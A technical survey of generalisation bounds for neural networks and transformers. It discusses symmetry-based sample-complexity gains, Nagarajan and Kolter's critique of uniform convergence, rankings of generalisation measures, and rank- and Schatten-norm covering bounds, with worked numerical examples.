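The factor |G| comes from theories about kernels. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested it on small ordinary networks. The inputs were points in a ring around the origin, and the label depended on the sign of cos(mθ), where θ is the point's angle. Rotations by multiples of 360/m degrees leave the label unchanged and form a group of size m. The experiment used seven values of m between 1 and 12, and 5 per cent of the labels were wrong.

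All the networks had 1,185 parameters. The invariant version averaged its output over the m rotated copies of each input. For each version, Adly recorded the smallest training set, on a grid from 50 to 6,400 examples, that let at least three of five runs reach 80 per cent accuracy.

The task became harder as m grew, because the labels alternated more finely. Doubling m multiplied the number of examples needed by about 3.7 for the ordinary network and by about 1.5 for the invariant one. The invariant network's advantage therefore grew like m^1.28, while theory predicts m¹.

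Adly's study is weak evidence for a factor of exactly |G|. The exponent is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.63 to 1.72 when the interval accounts for the choice of group sizes as well as variation between runs. A repetition with a finer grid of sample sizes gave −0.82. In another replication, the exponent fell from about 0.96 to 0.14 when the accuracy target rose from 70 to 85 per cent. Adly also chose to analyse the ratio only after seeing the data, and calls the study exploratory.

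A control with a wrong group tested whether any averaging of this kind would help, using the same number of rotated copies but only 0.7 times the correct angle between them. The number of examples needed grew faster with m than for the ordinary network, giving an exponent of −0.77 for the relative advantage. Adly considers this the clearest finding and gives an interval of 0.79 to 3.26, which excludes zero. The interval is centred near 2.05, the difference between 1.28 and −0.77, so it probably compares the wrong rotations with the right ones. If so, it shows that alignment matters, but is less direct evidence that the wrong rotations are worse than no constraint. For most m, the wrong rotations do not form a group. With m = 4, for example, they are 0, 63, 126 and 189 degrees, and another step of 63 degrees does not return to 0.

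A network that averaged over rotated copies only during training did not reach the target accuracy where the invariant network reached it. Averaging at test time as well made its results identical to those of the invariant network, because the two networks then carry out the same calculation.

A low bound on the generalisation gap does not show that a network has the right symmetry. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, bound the gap for networks with one equivariant layer, a pooling step and a linear output. Their main term is 2bM₁M₂/√n, where n is the number of training examples and b, M₁ and M₂ are upper limits on the norms of the input, the output weights and the filters. With average pooling, sharing a filter across |G| positions multiplies the norm of the full weight matrix by √|G|, and pooling divides the norm of the output layer by the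 same amount, so the group size |G| cancels. Some ways of sharing weights that are not equivariant give a similar bound.

### Targets that are only partly symmetric

If the target is not quite invariant, averaging also removes part of the target. In the linear case above, let b now be the mean square of that part. Averaging the least-squares predictor adds b to its expected loss and still removes σ²A/(n − D − 1). This reduction in estimation error shrinks as n grows, but the approximation error b does not.

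For permutations of ten numbers with σ² = 1 and b = 0.05, the gain and loss from averaging are equal at n = 191. Averaging helps with fewer examples and hurts with more. At n = 100 it helps for b up to 0.10, but at n = 1,000 only for b up to 0.009.

Requiring only approximate invariance can reduce the approximation error. Bietti and colleagues allow averaging over transformations that need not form a group, such as shifts by a few pixels. The average can give small transformations more weight than large ones. This weakens the parts of a function that vary under the transformations but doesn't remove them entirely. It suits targets that change slowly under small deformations.

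A ring of T positions has only T shifts, but at least 1.714ᵀ rearrangements count as small deformations under one of Bietti and colleagues' definitions, which is more than 10²³ for 100 positions. The gain in effective examples is still exponential in T but smaller than under exact invariance. The theorem raises the invariant gain to the power 1/α, where α > 1 describes how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decrease. With α = 2, a gain of 10,000 becomes 100. Bietti and colleagues leave a precise account of the trade-off between approximation and estimation to future work. Behboodi and Cesa point to later work by Petrache and Trivedi that relates generalisation to the mismatch between the symmetries of the data and the model.

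### Data that favour some orientations

Elesedy and Zaidi's calculation does not apply when the input distribution is not invariant, even if the target is. Averaging can then increase the loss. Suppose an object appears upright 90 per cent of the time and upside down otherwise, and the correct output is always 1. A model that outputs 1 for upright objects and 3 for inverted ones has a mean squared error of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Averaging the two outputs with equal weight gives 2 for both orientations, which raises the error to 1.

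Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, propose a test for such imbalances. They randomly transform half of a dataset and train a small network to tell the transformed examples from the rest. If the data are symmetric, accuracy on new examples stays near 50 per cent. If every image is upright and the transformations are rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the best possible accuracy is 87.5 per cent, because a quarter of the transformed images remain upright.

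Four common datasets of three-dimensional structures are far from uniform under rotation: QM9 and MD17 (molecules), OC20 (molecules on catalyst surfaces) and ModelNet40 (everyday shapes). Some preferred orientations are only conventions of the people who prepared the data, but a model can still use them if they correlate with the labels.

Lawrence and colleagues also analyse linear regression with an invariant target and asymmetric data. A case with two features shows the main effect. Let the group flip the sign of x₂, let the target be x₁, and let the two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Least squares has an expected excess risk of 2σ²/(n − 3). Averaging the fitted model deletes the weight on x₂, and the excess risk becomes

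σ²/((1 − ρ²)(n − 3)).

With σ² = 1, n = 103 and ρ = 0.99, deleting one weight after fitting raises the excess risk from 0.02 to 0.50. When x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, least squares estimates their individual weights poorly, but the errors in the two weights largely cancel. Deleting one weight leaves the error in the other uncancelled. Fitting with x₁ alone from the start gives an excess risk of only 0.01.

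In linear regression, such a constrained fit is equivalent to training on every transformed copy of each example. Lawrence and colleagues prove that the constraint always helps when there are clearly more examples than features and no penalty on the weights. With more features than examples, it can hurt even if the data are symmetric, because a non-invariant feature may carry useful information about an invariant one. In their neural network experiments, equivariant methods helped on some asymmetric datasets but not on others, particularly those where orientation helped predict the label.

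Beck and Ochs (2026, first released in 2025) avoid the problem in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* by weighting each member of an orbit by how likely it is in the data. In the example with the upright object, the weighted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and the error falls from 0.4 to 0.04. For squared error and an invariant target, this weighted average never increases the expected loss. With these weights, the product of the remainder with any invariant function again averages to zero over the data, so removing the remainder lowers the loss by the remainder's mean square, as it does for symmetric data. The weighted average also works for infinite groups that have no uniform average, such as all translations of a plane.

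Averaging also lowers the divergence term in a PAC-Bayes bound. Many functions have the same average, and merging them can only make the learned distribution harder to tell apart from the one fixed in advance. For the earlier linear function 3x₁ + x₂, with Gaussian distributions of width 1 centred on the weights (3, 1) and (0, 0), the divergence is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Averaging the two coordinates equally keeps only the part of the weights along (1, 1), which is (2, 2), and reduces the divergence to (4 + 4)/2 = 4.

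In experiments, the resulting bounds held and were tighter than earlier ones. The weights in the average depend on the data distribution, which is unknown during training, so the operator is probably more useful for proofs than as a training method. The operator is unnecessary for a model that is equivariant by design.

Beck and Ochs also assume, for simplicity, that every transformation except the identity changes every input. Permutations of real-valued elements satisfy this unless two elements are equal, which has probability zero if the elements vary continuously. The assumption fails for word tokens, because swapping two copies of the same word leaves the input unchanged.

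## Why the bounds are loose for deep networks

Permutation symmetry does not tighten the bounds for language models, and the covering and norm-based bounds for deep networks are too large by many orders of magnitude. This is partly because of how the proofs treat depth, and partly because the bounds also cover functions that training never finds. In some cases, any uniform bound would be loose.

### The cost of depth

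The covering bounds for deep transformers contain the factor C^L L^(3/2), where C limits how much one layer amplifies an error in its input. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, summarise the main term as this factor times a limit on a matrix norm, divided by √n. If we set the norm limit to 1 and ignore logarithms, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds C^(2L) L³.

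| Layers | Examples needed, C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| 6 | 216 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 5.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 12 | 1,728 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 24 | 13,824 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 × 10³⁷ |

If every spectral norm is at most 1, the covering proof gives C = 5, and directly calculating attention's derivative gives C = 3. With C = 3 and 24 layers, the depth factor is about 3 × 10¹³, so it would take roughly 10²⁷ examples to bring the bound down to about 1. With a trillion examples, the bound is still about 33 million.

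For a 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix, which has a spectral norm of 1 but a (2,1)-norm of 1,024, the norm limit multiplies the number of examples required by another million. A more careful sum over the layers replaces L^(3/2) with a constant and lowers the requirement from 10²⁷ examples to about 6 × 10²². Both changes are small compared with the exponential factor.

Like a product of Lipschitz constants, the exponential factor assumes that the worst cases of all the layers line up. Real weights do not align this way. For example, if 24 very wide square matrices have independent normal entries, scaled so that each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, the product of their norms is about 17 million, but the norm of their product is only about 8. Trained weights are not random, but the small activations that Newhouse and colleagues measured in their transformers suggest that the worst cases do not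 line up there either.

The bounds are still too loose to be useful without the exponential factor. A bound based on the number of parameters avoids the factor, but a network with 24 layers and three 1,024 × 1,024 matrices per layer has about 75 million weights, so the bound is useful only with well over 75 million independent examples. Sakai and Imaizumi avoid the factor when they limit the ranks of the matrices, but still expect their bounds to be vacuous in practice.

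### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on standard datasets with random labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly. With ten equally common classes, such a network classifies only about 10 per cent of new examples correctly, so its generalisation gap is about 90 percentage points. Yet the same architecture generalises well when trained on the real labels. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) starts from this puzzle.

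The experiment implies a limit on how tight a uniform bound over the whole architecture can be. Suppose a network can fit any labels on a pool of 50,000 images, and that both the training data and new data come from this pool. After 25,000 random draws, at least half of the pool is missing from the training set. Some setting of the weights classifies every training image correctly and every other image in the pool incorrectly, so its training loss is 0 and its expected loss is at least 0.5. A uniform bound must be at least 0.5 to cover this function, even if training finds a network that is 95 per cent accurate on new images. A better proof cannot lower this number, because the architecture can represent the bad function.

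One way to tighten a bound is to exclude functions that training never chooses on real data. Norm-based bounds are meant to do this, on the assumption that networks trained on real labels have smaller weights than networks that memorise noise. Nagarajan and Kolter wrote that such a bound should be small, change with width and depth as the real generalisation gap does, apply to the network as trained, and grow when more of the training labels are random. No bound they knew of met all these conditions. They added that the bound should also shrink at the same rate as the real gap as the training set grows, a condition that earlier work had mostly overlooked.

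### Norm bounds that grow with more data

To test this last condition, Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024 on different numbers of MNIST digits. They trained on one example at a time and stopped when the correct class scored at least 10 higher than every other class on 99 per cent of the training images. This stopping rule made the networks comparable across training set sizes.

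As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell like n^(−0.43). But the distance between the initial and final weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Two well-known norm-based bounds contain this product divided by √n, along with a measure of the distance from the initial weights, and both grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error therefore fell by a factor of about 3.3 while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 6.6.

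Measuring distances from a better reference point would not have solved this, because networks trained from the same initial weights on two separate samples also ended up further apart as the samples grew, so no single point was close to all the solutions. The bounds scaled better with sample size when each training step used a larger batch of examples, so their growth depends on how the network is trained. Bounds based on the number of parameters do not have this problem, because their numerator does not depend on the trained weights.

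### A linear classifier that defeats uniform bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which a uniform bound fails even if the class of functions is narrowed further, to only those that training produces.

Each input has two parts. The first part has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where y is the label, 1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part is noise, with D independent normal coordinates, each with variance 32/D. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example. The weights on the first part become 2nu, and the weights on the second part become the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The predicted label is the sign of the total output.

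The first part contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the output for every input. The noise contribution depends on the input. With D = 1,024n, the three relevant cases are:

- **A new input.** Its noise is unrelated to the training noise and contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prediction is wrong only if this outweighs the 4, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.
- **A training input.** Its own noise vector is part of the weights and contributes about 32y. The output is close to 36y, so the prediction is right.
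- **A training input with its noise reversed.** The noise now contributes about −32y. The output is close to −28y, so the prediction is wrong.

Reversing the noise in every training example gives a second dataset that was as likely to occur as the first. A uniform bound may fail on a share δ of all possible datasets, but on the rest it must hold for every function. If δ is at most 1/4, the bound must hold for both datasets in at least half of all cases. It must then cover a classifier trained on the first dataset and evaluated on the second. This classifier's expected loss is almost 0, but its average loss on the second dataset is 1, so the bound must be close to 1.

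The loss on the sample here is much higher than the expected loss, which is the harmless direction. The argument might therefore not apply to a bound that only limits how far the expected loss can exceed the training loss. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but point out that existing techniques limit the difference in both directions. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually limit only one direction, are nearly vacuous in this example.

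Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000, trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the nearest position on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these new points, although it did well on random test points, because its decision boundary had bent around the individual training points. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with many tiny fluctuations, which rarely affect new inputs but make uniform bounds too loose to be useful.

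The proof covers constructed problems and does not show that uniform bounds must fail for transformers. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform bounds may still work if training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The example is also consistent with classical learning theory. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable under every distribution, but a single algorithm can generalise on a single distribution without it.

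### Bounding a simpler stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that a uniform bound can still do part of the work. They compare the trained model h with a surrogate g, a simpler model that behaves almost like h, and split the average gap into three parts:

E[R(h) − R̂(h)] = E[R(h) − R(g)] + E[R(g) − R̂(g)] + E[R̂(g) − R̂(h)].

Only the middle term, the surrogate's generalisation gap, needs a uniform bound. The other two terms are the differences between the surrogate and the trained model in expected loss and in training loss.

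In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a surrogate that outputs 4y for every input and is always right. This surrogate is the same function whatever the training data, so its class has one member and its gap is zero. The trained classifier differs from it on about 3 new inputs in 100,000. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this simplification and objected that a bound on the simpler classifier does not fully explain why the original one generalises. The rest of the explanation is in the first term, which requires a separate argument, in this case the direct calculation for the noise.

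Negrea and colleagues apply the approach to linear regression with more features than examples. The trained model is the smallest weight vector that fits every noisy training label exactly. They prove that no class containing it with probability above 2/3 can have a uniform bound that shrinks to zero. Their surrogate is the smallest weight vector that fits the same labels with the noise removed. Constructing it requires knowing the noise, so it is used only in the proof. If the features have many low-variance directions that can fit the noise with little effect on predictions, the surrogate's gap does shrink to zero. The first term also shrinks to zero, and the last term approaches the noise variance σ². Since the trained model has zero training loss, its expected loss approaches σ², the lowest possible value.

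*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original model but requires the bound to hold only for functions that fit the training data exactly. This avoids the problematic pairing in the linear example, because the classifier trained on the original dataset does not fit the reversed one. For linear regression with normally distributed features, the bound explains why some models generalise well despite fitting noisy labels perfectly. Both replies show that uniform arguments can still work for particular linear problems. Extending them to a deep transformer would require a suitable surrogate, or a tight bound over all the transformers that fit the data.

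### Ranking networks instead of bounding their error

A bound of 10¹³ might still be informative if the bound were always larger for networks that generalise worse. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this for more than 40 measures, some from bounds and others from experiments. They trained over 10,000 convolutional image classifiers. The main results come from the 2,187 combinations of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate. All the networks were trained to about the same loss on CIFAR-10.

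Each measure's score is its Kendall rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance. The second column in the table compares only networks that differ in only one setting, and averages the results over the seven settings. This prevents a measure from scoring well just because it tracks one influential setting. A measure that followed depth perfectly and otherwise guessed would score 0.362 in the first column but only 0.11 in the second.

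| Measure | All networks | One setting changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap with random errors of about 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

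The path norm combines the weights along every path from an input to an output. Sharpness is how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss. Even a nearly perfect measure would get only the score in the last row, because many networks had very similar gaps.

The bound based on spectral norms put only about 23 per cent of pairs in the right order, so the reverse ranking would have been much more accurate. Its score was particularly low (−0.908) when only the depth changed. The deeper networks in this study tended to generalise better, but the bound grew with each added layer. The best sharpness measure put about 74 per cent of pairs in the right order.

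*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages can hide consistent failures. It argued that a theory of generalisation should predict the effect of every change it is meant to cover, so it judged each measure by its worst result. The paper tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN in about 1.6 million comparisons. Each comparison used two networks that differed in one setting and checked whether the measure correctly predicted which had the larger generalisation gap. Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which its prediction was wrong in every run.

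This standard is strict because a single bad case is enough to fail it, so the results for separate settings are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some norm-based bounds grew with n in small, shallow networks, much as Nagarajan and Kolter had found. The effect of depth was difficult to predict with any measure, although a few based on PAC-Bayes did well for some changes. Changing the width hardly affected the generalisation gap, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the random variation between runs.

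Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why a norm can predict generalisation in one experiment and fail in another. Doubling all the classifier's weights doubles their norm but leaves every prediction unchanged, so a small norm cannot be the cause of good generalisation. The two may be correlated under one training method but not under another.

### Newer tests, including one on GPT-2

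Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that changing the optimiser or learning rate can break this connection in ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. They trained it on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), where these changes barely affected the test error. With one common optimiser, the path norm was around 10⁵ on small training sets and fell steadily with more data. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Cutting the second optimiser's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm to between 10⁵ and 10⁶ on small training sets, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as the data grew.

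A measure based on the size of a network's weights can provably change even when the learned function does not. In networks with suitable normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant does not change the output. Training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay can therefore produce the same function at every step as training with an exponentially increasing learning rate. The weights have very different sizes in the two cases, so any measure that depends on their size will also differ.

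One of the better PAC-Bayes measures was less sensitive to the optimiser, but gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. A different PAC-Bayes bound ranked the three datasets correctly and was fairly close to the real errors. It uses the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels, which Zhang and Louis estimate with an infinitely wide network. Because this calculation does not include the optimiser or learning rate, the bound is stable but cannot explain why one way of training works better than another.

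Measures of sharpness have had mixed results in recent work. *Flatness After All?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between one such measure and the generalisation gap, equivalent to ordering about 92 per cent of pairs correctly. The measure is an approximate rank of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. The correlation is much higher than the scores in Jiang and colleagues' study, but the two studies use different sets of networks, so their results are not directly comparable. A high average also does not rule out the consistent failures that Dziugaite and colleagues looked for.

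*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2, a transformer, trained on WikiText-2 with three optimisers and various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay. Ordinary sharpness did not reliably indicate the generalisation gap. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, it had a strong negative correlation with the gap, so sharper solutions tended to generalise better. The paper's proposed measure did better. One small language model and one dataset are too little to show which measure is best, but the result is good reason not to apply the 2019 rankings from image classifiers to transformers.

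### Why no bound can be tight in every case

A theorem by Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, partly explains the poor results in these comparisons. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true expected loss for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They prove that no bound that uses only the training set, the learned function and the function class can be uniformly tight when the class is very flexible.

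The argument uses the VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. We label V such images at random, use half of them for training, and compare two algorithms. The first ignores the data and always outputs one fixed function, which happens to match all the true labels, so its expected loss is 0. The second outputs a random function that fits the training labels. It is wrong on about half of the remaining images, so its expected loss over all V images is about 1/4.

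In both cases, the learned function is a random labelling of the images that agrees with the training set. We cannot tell from the function or the training set which algorithm produced them, so any estimate of the expected loss must be the same in both cases, and it is wrong by at least 1/8 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that such failures affect about half of the combinations of algorithms and distributions in this setting.

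Knowing the algorithm does not always make a tight bound possible. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits and the label says whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned rule has an expected loss of either 0 or 1/2. With fewer examples than bits, several rules fit the data, and the algorithm must favour some over others. It succeeds if the true rule is among those it favours, but the training data cannot show whether it is. For a broad group of such algorithms, Gastpar and colleagues prove that every estimate of the loss is wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.14. An algorithm that learns some of these rules well therefore cannot have a bound that is tight for all of them.

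These theorems do not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular trained network. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the results cover and whether uniform tightness matters. Testing on held-out data avoids the problem because the bound then has to cover only one fixed function, but the test measures the error without explaining it. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish bounds for very flexible models state the distributions or algorithms for which the bounds should be tight.

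Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues later identified one such condition in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025). A tight bound exists if an algorithm's loss is stable enough under changes to its training data. Certain preferences for some functions over others make an algorithm too unstable to have one. Even when a tight bound exists, it may not be possible to calculate it for a large network. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) notes that stability bounds often rely on how much the weights change, and can also be vacuous for large models that fit their training data exactly.

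## Tightening the bounds with rank, singular values and data structure

The norm-based bounds for deep transformers contain the factor C^L because the log size of their covers grows like 1/ε². Bounds based on the number of weights avoid this factor, but they grow with that number, which is large in a large network. Low-rank matrices have fewer free weights, and many trained matrices are low rank or close to it.

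### Covers for low-rank matrices

It takes r(d + k − r) numbers to specify a k × d matrix of rank r. Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, turns this count into a cover. For matrices of rank at most r and spectral norm at most B_W, and inputs of length at most B_X,

ln N ≤ r(d + k − r) ln(aB_XB_W/ε),

where a is a constant. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of rank 64 then counts as 126,976 numbers instead of 1,048,576.

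The proof writes the matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V each have r orthonormal columns and Σ holds the r singular values, and covers the three factors separately. A second version assumes that the matrix's columns all lie in one r-dimensional subspace, which reduces the count to rd. The subspace must be known before training, so this version is less useful for a trained network.

The norm-based covers are still smaller at coarse scales, so Truong uses whichever cover is smaller at each scale of Dudley's integral. With a norm-based cover alone, the integral's cut-off produces a factor of ln n. The rank-based cover needs no cut-off, because its integral is finite down to ε = 0. Truong's bound on the generalisation gap of a one-layer transformer therefore shrinks like 1/√n instead of (ln n)/√n. Like the bound of Trauger and Tewari, it does not depend on the sequence length.

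This gain is modest. The rank-based cover only helps once n exceeds roughly the number of free weights. With norm limits of 1, a billion examples and a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, and leaving out constants, the factor in front of 1/√n is about 11.4 for the norm-based cover alone. Adding the new cover lowers it to 9.0 at full rank and to 7.9 at rank 64. Rank matters little here because it appears only inside a logarithm. (The published corollary also has rd where the lemma gives r(2d − r), so it undercounts by a factor of up to two.)

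Truong notes that trained transformer matrices usually have full rank in floating-point arithmetic, although their singular values may fall off quickly. Keeping only the r largest singular values changes the output by at most B_Xσᵣ₊₁, where σᵣ₊₁ is the largest one dropped, so one can choose r to suit the accuracy required. In a deep network, however, later layers can amplify this change by a factor of C^L, so dropping singular values is safe only if they are extremely small.

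### Splitting a matrix at a threshold

Sakai and Imaizumi cover the small singular values instead of dropping them. The method comes from Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, who developed it for ordinary deep networks. It measures a matrix by the sum

S_p(W) = Σᵢ σᵢᵖ,

where the Schatten index p lies between 0 and 2. For p = 0 the sum is the rank, and for p = 2 it is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Values in between act as a soft rank, in which small singular values count for less than large ones.

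The proof splits a d × d matrix into a part W₁ with the singular values above a threshold τ and a part W₂ with the rest.

- Each singular value in W₁ adds more than τᵖ to the sum, so W₁ has rank at most S_p/τᵖ. A rank-based cover of W₁ has a log size of about d·S_p/τᵖ.
- W₂ has at most d singular values, none above τ, so its Frobenius norm is at most τ√d. A norm-based cover of W₂ has a log size of about τ²d²/ε².

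Raising τ makes the first cover smaller and the second larger. The two are equal at τ = (S_pε²/d)^(1/(p+2)), which gives

ln N ≲ S_p^(2/(p+2)) · d^((2p+2)/(p+2)) · ε^(−2p/(p+2)).

For p = 0 this is rd, and ε appears only in the logarithms the formula omits. For p = 2 it grows like 1/ε, slower than the 1/ε² of a purely norm-based cover.

The best index depends on the accuracy required. The table shows the formula for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Its rank is 1,024, but its squared Frobenius norm is only 1.64.

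| Index p | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rank) | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 1/2 | 281,000 | 707,000 | 1,780,000 |
| 1 | 184,000 | 853,000 | 3,960,000 |
| 2 (Frobenius) | 420,000 | 4,200,000 | 42,000,000 |

The best index in the table is 1 at ε = 0.1 but 0 at ε = 0.001, even though the matrix has full rank and its singular values decay. Deep networks need very fine covers (small ε), which favours using the rank (index 0).

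### Choosing the index after training

A cover must be fixed before the data are seen, but the singular values are known only after training. The proof therefore divides the failure probability among all possible choices, as in the Occam bound. Ledent and colleagues give every combination of layer ranks an equal share. A network with L layers of width at most w has at most wᴸ combinations, which adds L ln w inside a square root. For 24 layers of width 1,024, this term is about 166, which adds only about 0.013 to the bound with a million examples.

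The main term of their rank-based bound is much larger. It contains the factor 240 ln n/√n, which stays above 1 until n reaches about 16 million, even without the factors that depend on rank or width.

For transformers, Sakai and Imaizumi allow a separate index p for each layer's query-key product, value matrix and feed-forward matrix, giving 3L indices in total. Because p can take any value from 0 to 2, they first prove the bound for a finite grid of indices and for ranges of S_p that double in size, then round each index up to the next grid point. This adds L ln(L + ln d) inside the square root, or about 82 for the same network.

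Combining the covers of all layers requires an accuracy of about ε/(L·C^L) for each matrix. Substituting this into the cover gives the main term of the bound on the gap:

√(ln(nT)/n) · Σ over all 3L matrices of S_p^(1/(p+2)) · C^(Lp/(p+2)) · L^(p/(p+2)) · d^((p+1)/(p+2)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every choice of indices at once, so one can use the indices that make it smallest. The depth factor C^L disappears at p = 0 and becomes C^(L/2) at p = 2. The limits on the spectral norms, which determine C, still have to be set in advance.

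The sequence length T appears in a logarithm, as in the bound of Edelman and colleagues.

### What the new bound gains with depth

Sakai and Imaizumi compare their bound with the earlier ones under three sets of constraints. Each table entry is the factor that multiplies 1/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. All the spectral norms are at most a constant.

| Further limit on the matrices | Sakai and Imaizumi | Edelman and colleagues | Trauger and Tewari |
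|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm at most F | √F · C^(L/2) · L · d^(3/4) | F · C^L · L^(3/2) · √d | F · C^L · L^(3/2) · d |
| Rank at most r | √(rLd) | C^L · L^(3/2) · √(rd) | C^L · L^(3/2) · √r · d |
| None | d√L | C^L · L^(3/2) · d | C^L · L^(3/2) · d^(3/2) |

For 24 layers of width 1,024 and rank 64, with C = 3, the factor √(rLd) is about 1,250, while the corresponding factor for Edelman and colleagues is about 8.5 × 10¹⁵. Bringing the first term down to 1 takes about 1.6 million examples, and bringing the second down to 1 takes about 7 × 10³¹.

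Some of this advantage depends on the table's use of worst-case inequalities to convert rank and Frobenius limits into the norms used in the earlier bounds. A particular matrix, especially a sparse one, can have norms much smaller than the upper limits these inequalities give.

The first column also assumes that all matrices share one index, chosen before training. This lets the proof distribute the permitted error better among the layers. If the indices are chosen after training, the formula gives L√(rd) instead of √(rLd). For the same network this is about 6,100, which requires 38 million examples.

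The logarithms left out of the table probably also depend on depth. A rank-based cover has a factor of ln(1/ε), and the early layers need an ε of about C^(−L), which makes this factor about L ln C. If C is above 1, √(rLd) becomes roughly L√(rd) even when the index is fixed in advance, though this is still far slower than exponential growth.

The last row is close to an ordinary parameter count, since the square of d√L is a third of the network's 3Ld² weights. Counting weights is therefore enough to remove C^L, even without low rank. Low rank reduces the count from about d² per matrix to about 2rd.

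### A test on trained BERT models

Sakai and Imaizumi compared how the main factors in their bound and in that of Edelman and colleagues grow with model size. They used BERT Miniatures, a set of small BERT models of different depths and widths that Turc and colleagues released in 2019. They adapted both factors to BERT's architecture, calculated them from the trained weights and divided each series by its value for the smallest model, so the results show relative growth but not the size of either bound. Sakai and Imaizumi's factor grew more slowly with both depth and width.

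The best index was p = 0 for every matrix in every model, so the experiment showed no benefit from intermediate indices. For attention, this is partly due to the architecture. Each head has 64 dimensions, so its query-key and value-output matrices have rank at most 64 regardless of training. The singular values of the feed-forward matrices decay more slowly, and the extra depth and width factors outweighed any benefit from a positive index.

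If the feed-forward matrices have full rank, as trained matrices usually do, the selected bound counts all their weights. The improvement over the norm-based factor would then come from the head size and from counting weights, with little contribution from the learned singular values. Larger improvements would need singular values that decay much faster, or a proof that works with coarser covers in the early layers.

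Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be vacuous here. They could not compare these bounds with real generalisation gaps because the released models do not come with their training losses.

The theorem covers a simpler network than BERT, with one attention head per layer, no skip connections, and a projection in place of layer normalisation. The networks of Edelman and colleagues share the last two simplifications. Extending the proof to real normalisation requires additional control of the errors. The analysis does not account for how training reached the weights or whether the vectors inside the network occupy only a few dimensions.

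### A faster rate for the excess risk

None of these bounds on the generalisation gap shrinks faster than 1/√n. Li and colleagues instead bound the excess risk of the transformer with the lowest training loss, and report a rate of 1/n. They use the offset Rademacher complexity, which Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan introduced in 2015. For a class of functions g it is

E[ sup over g of (1/n) Σᵢ (σᵢ g(zᵢ) − β g(zᵢ)²) ],

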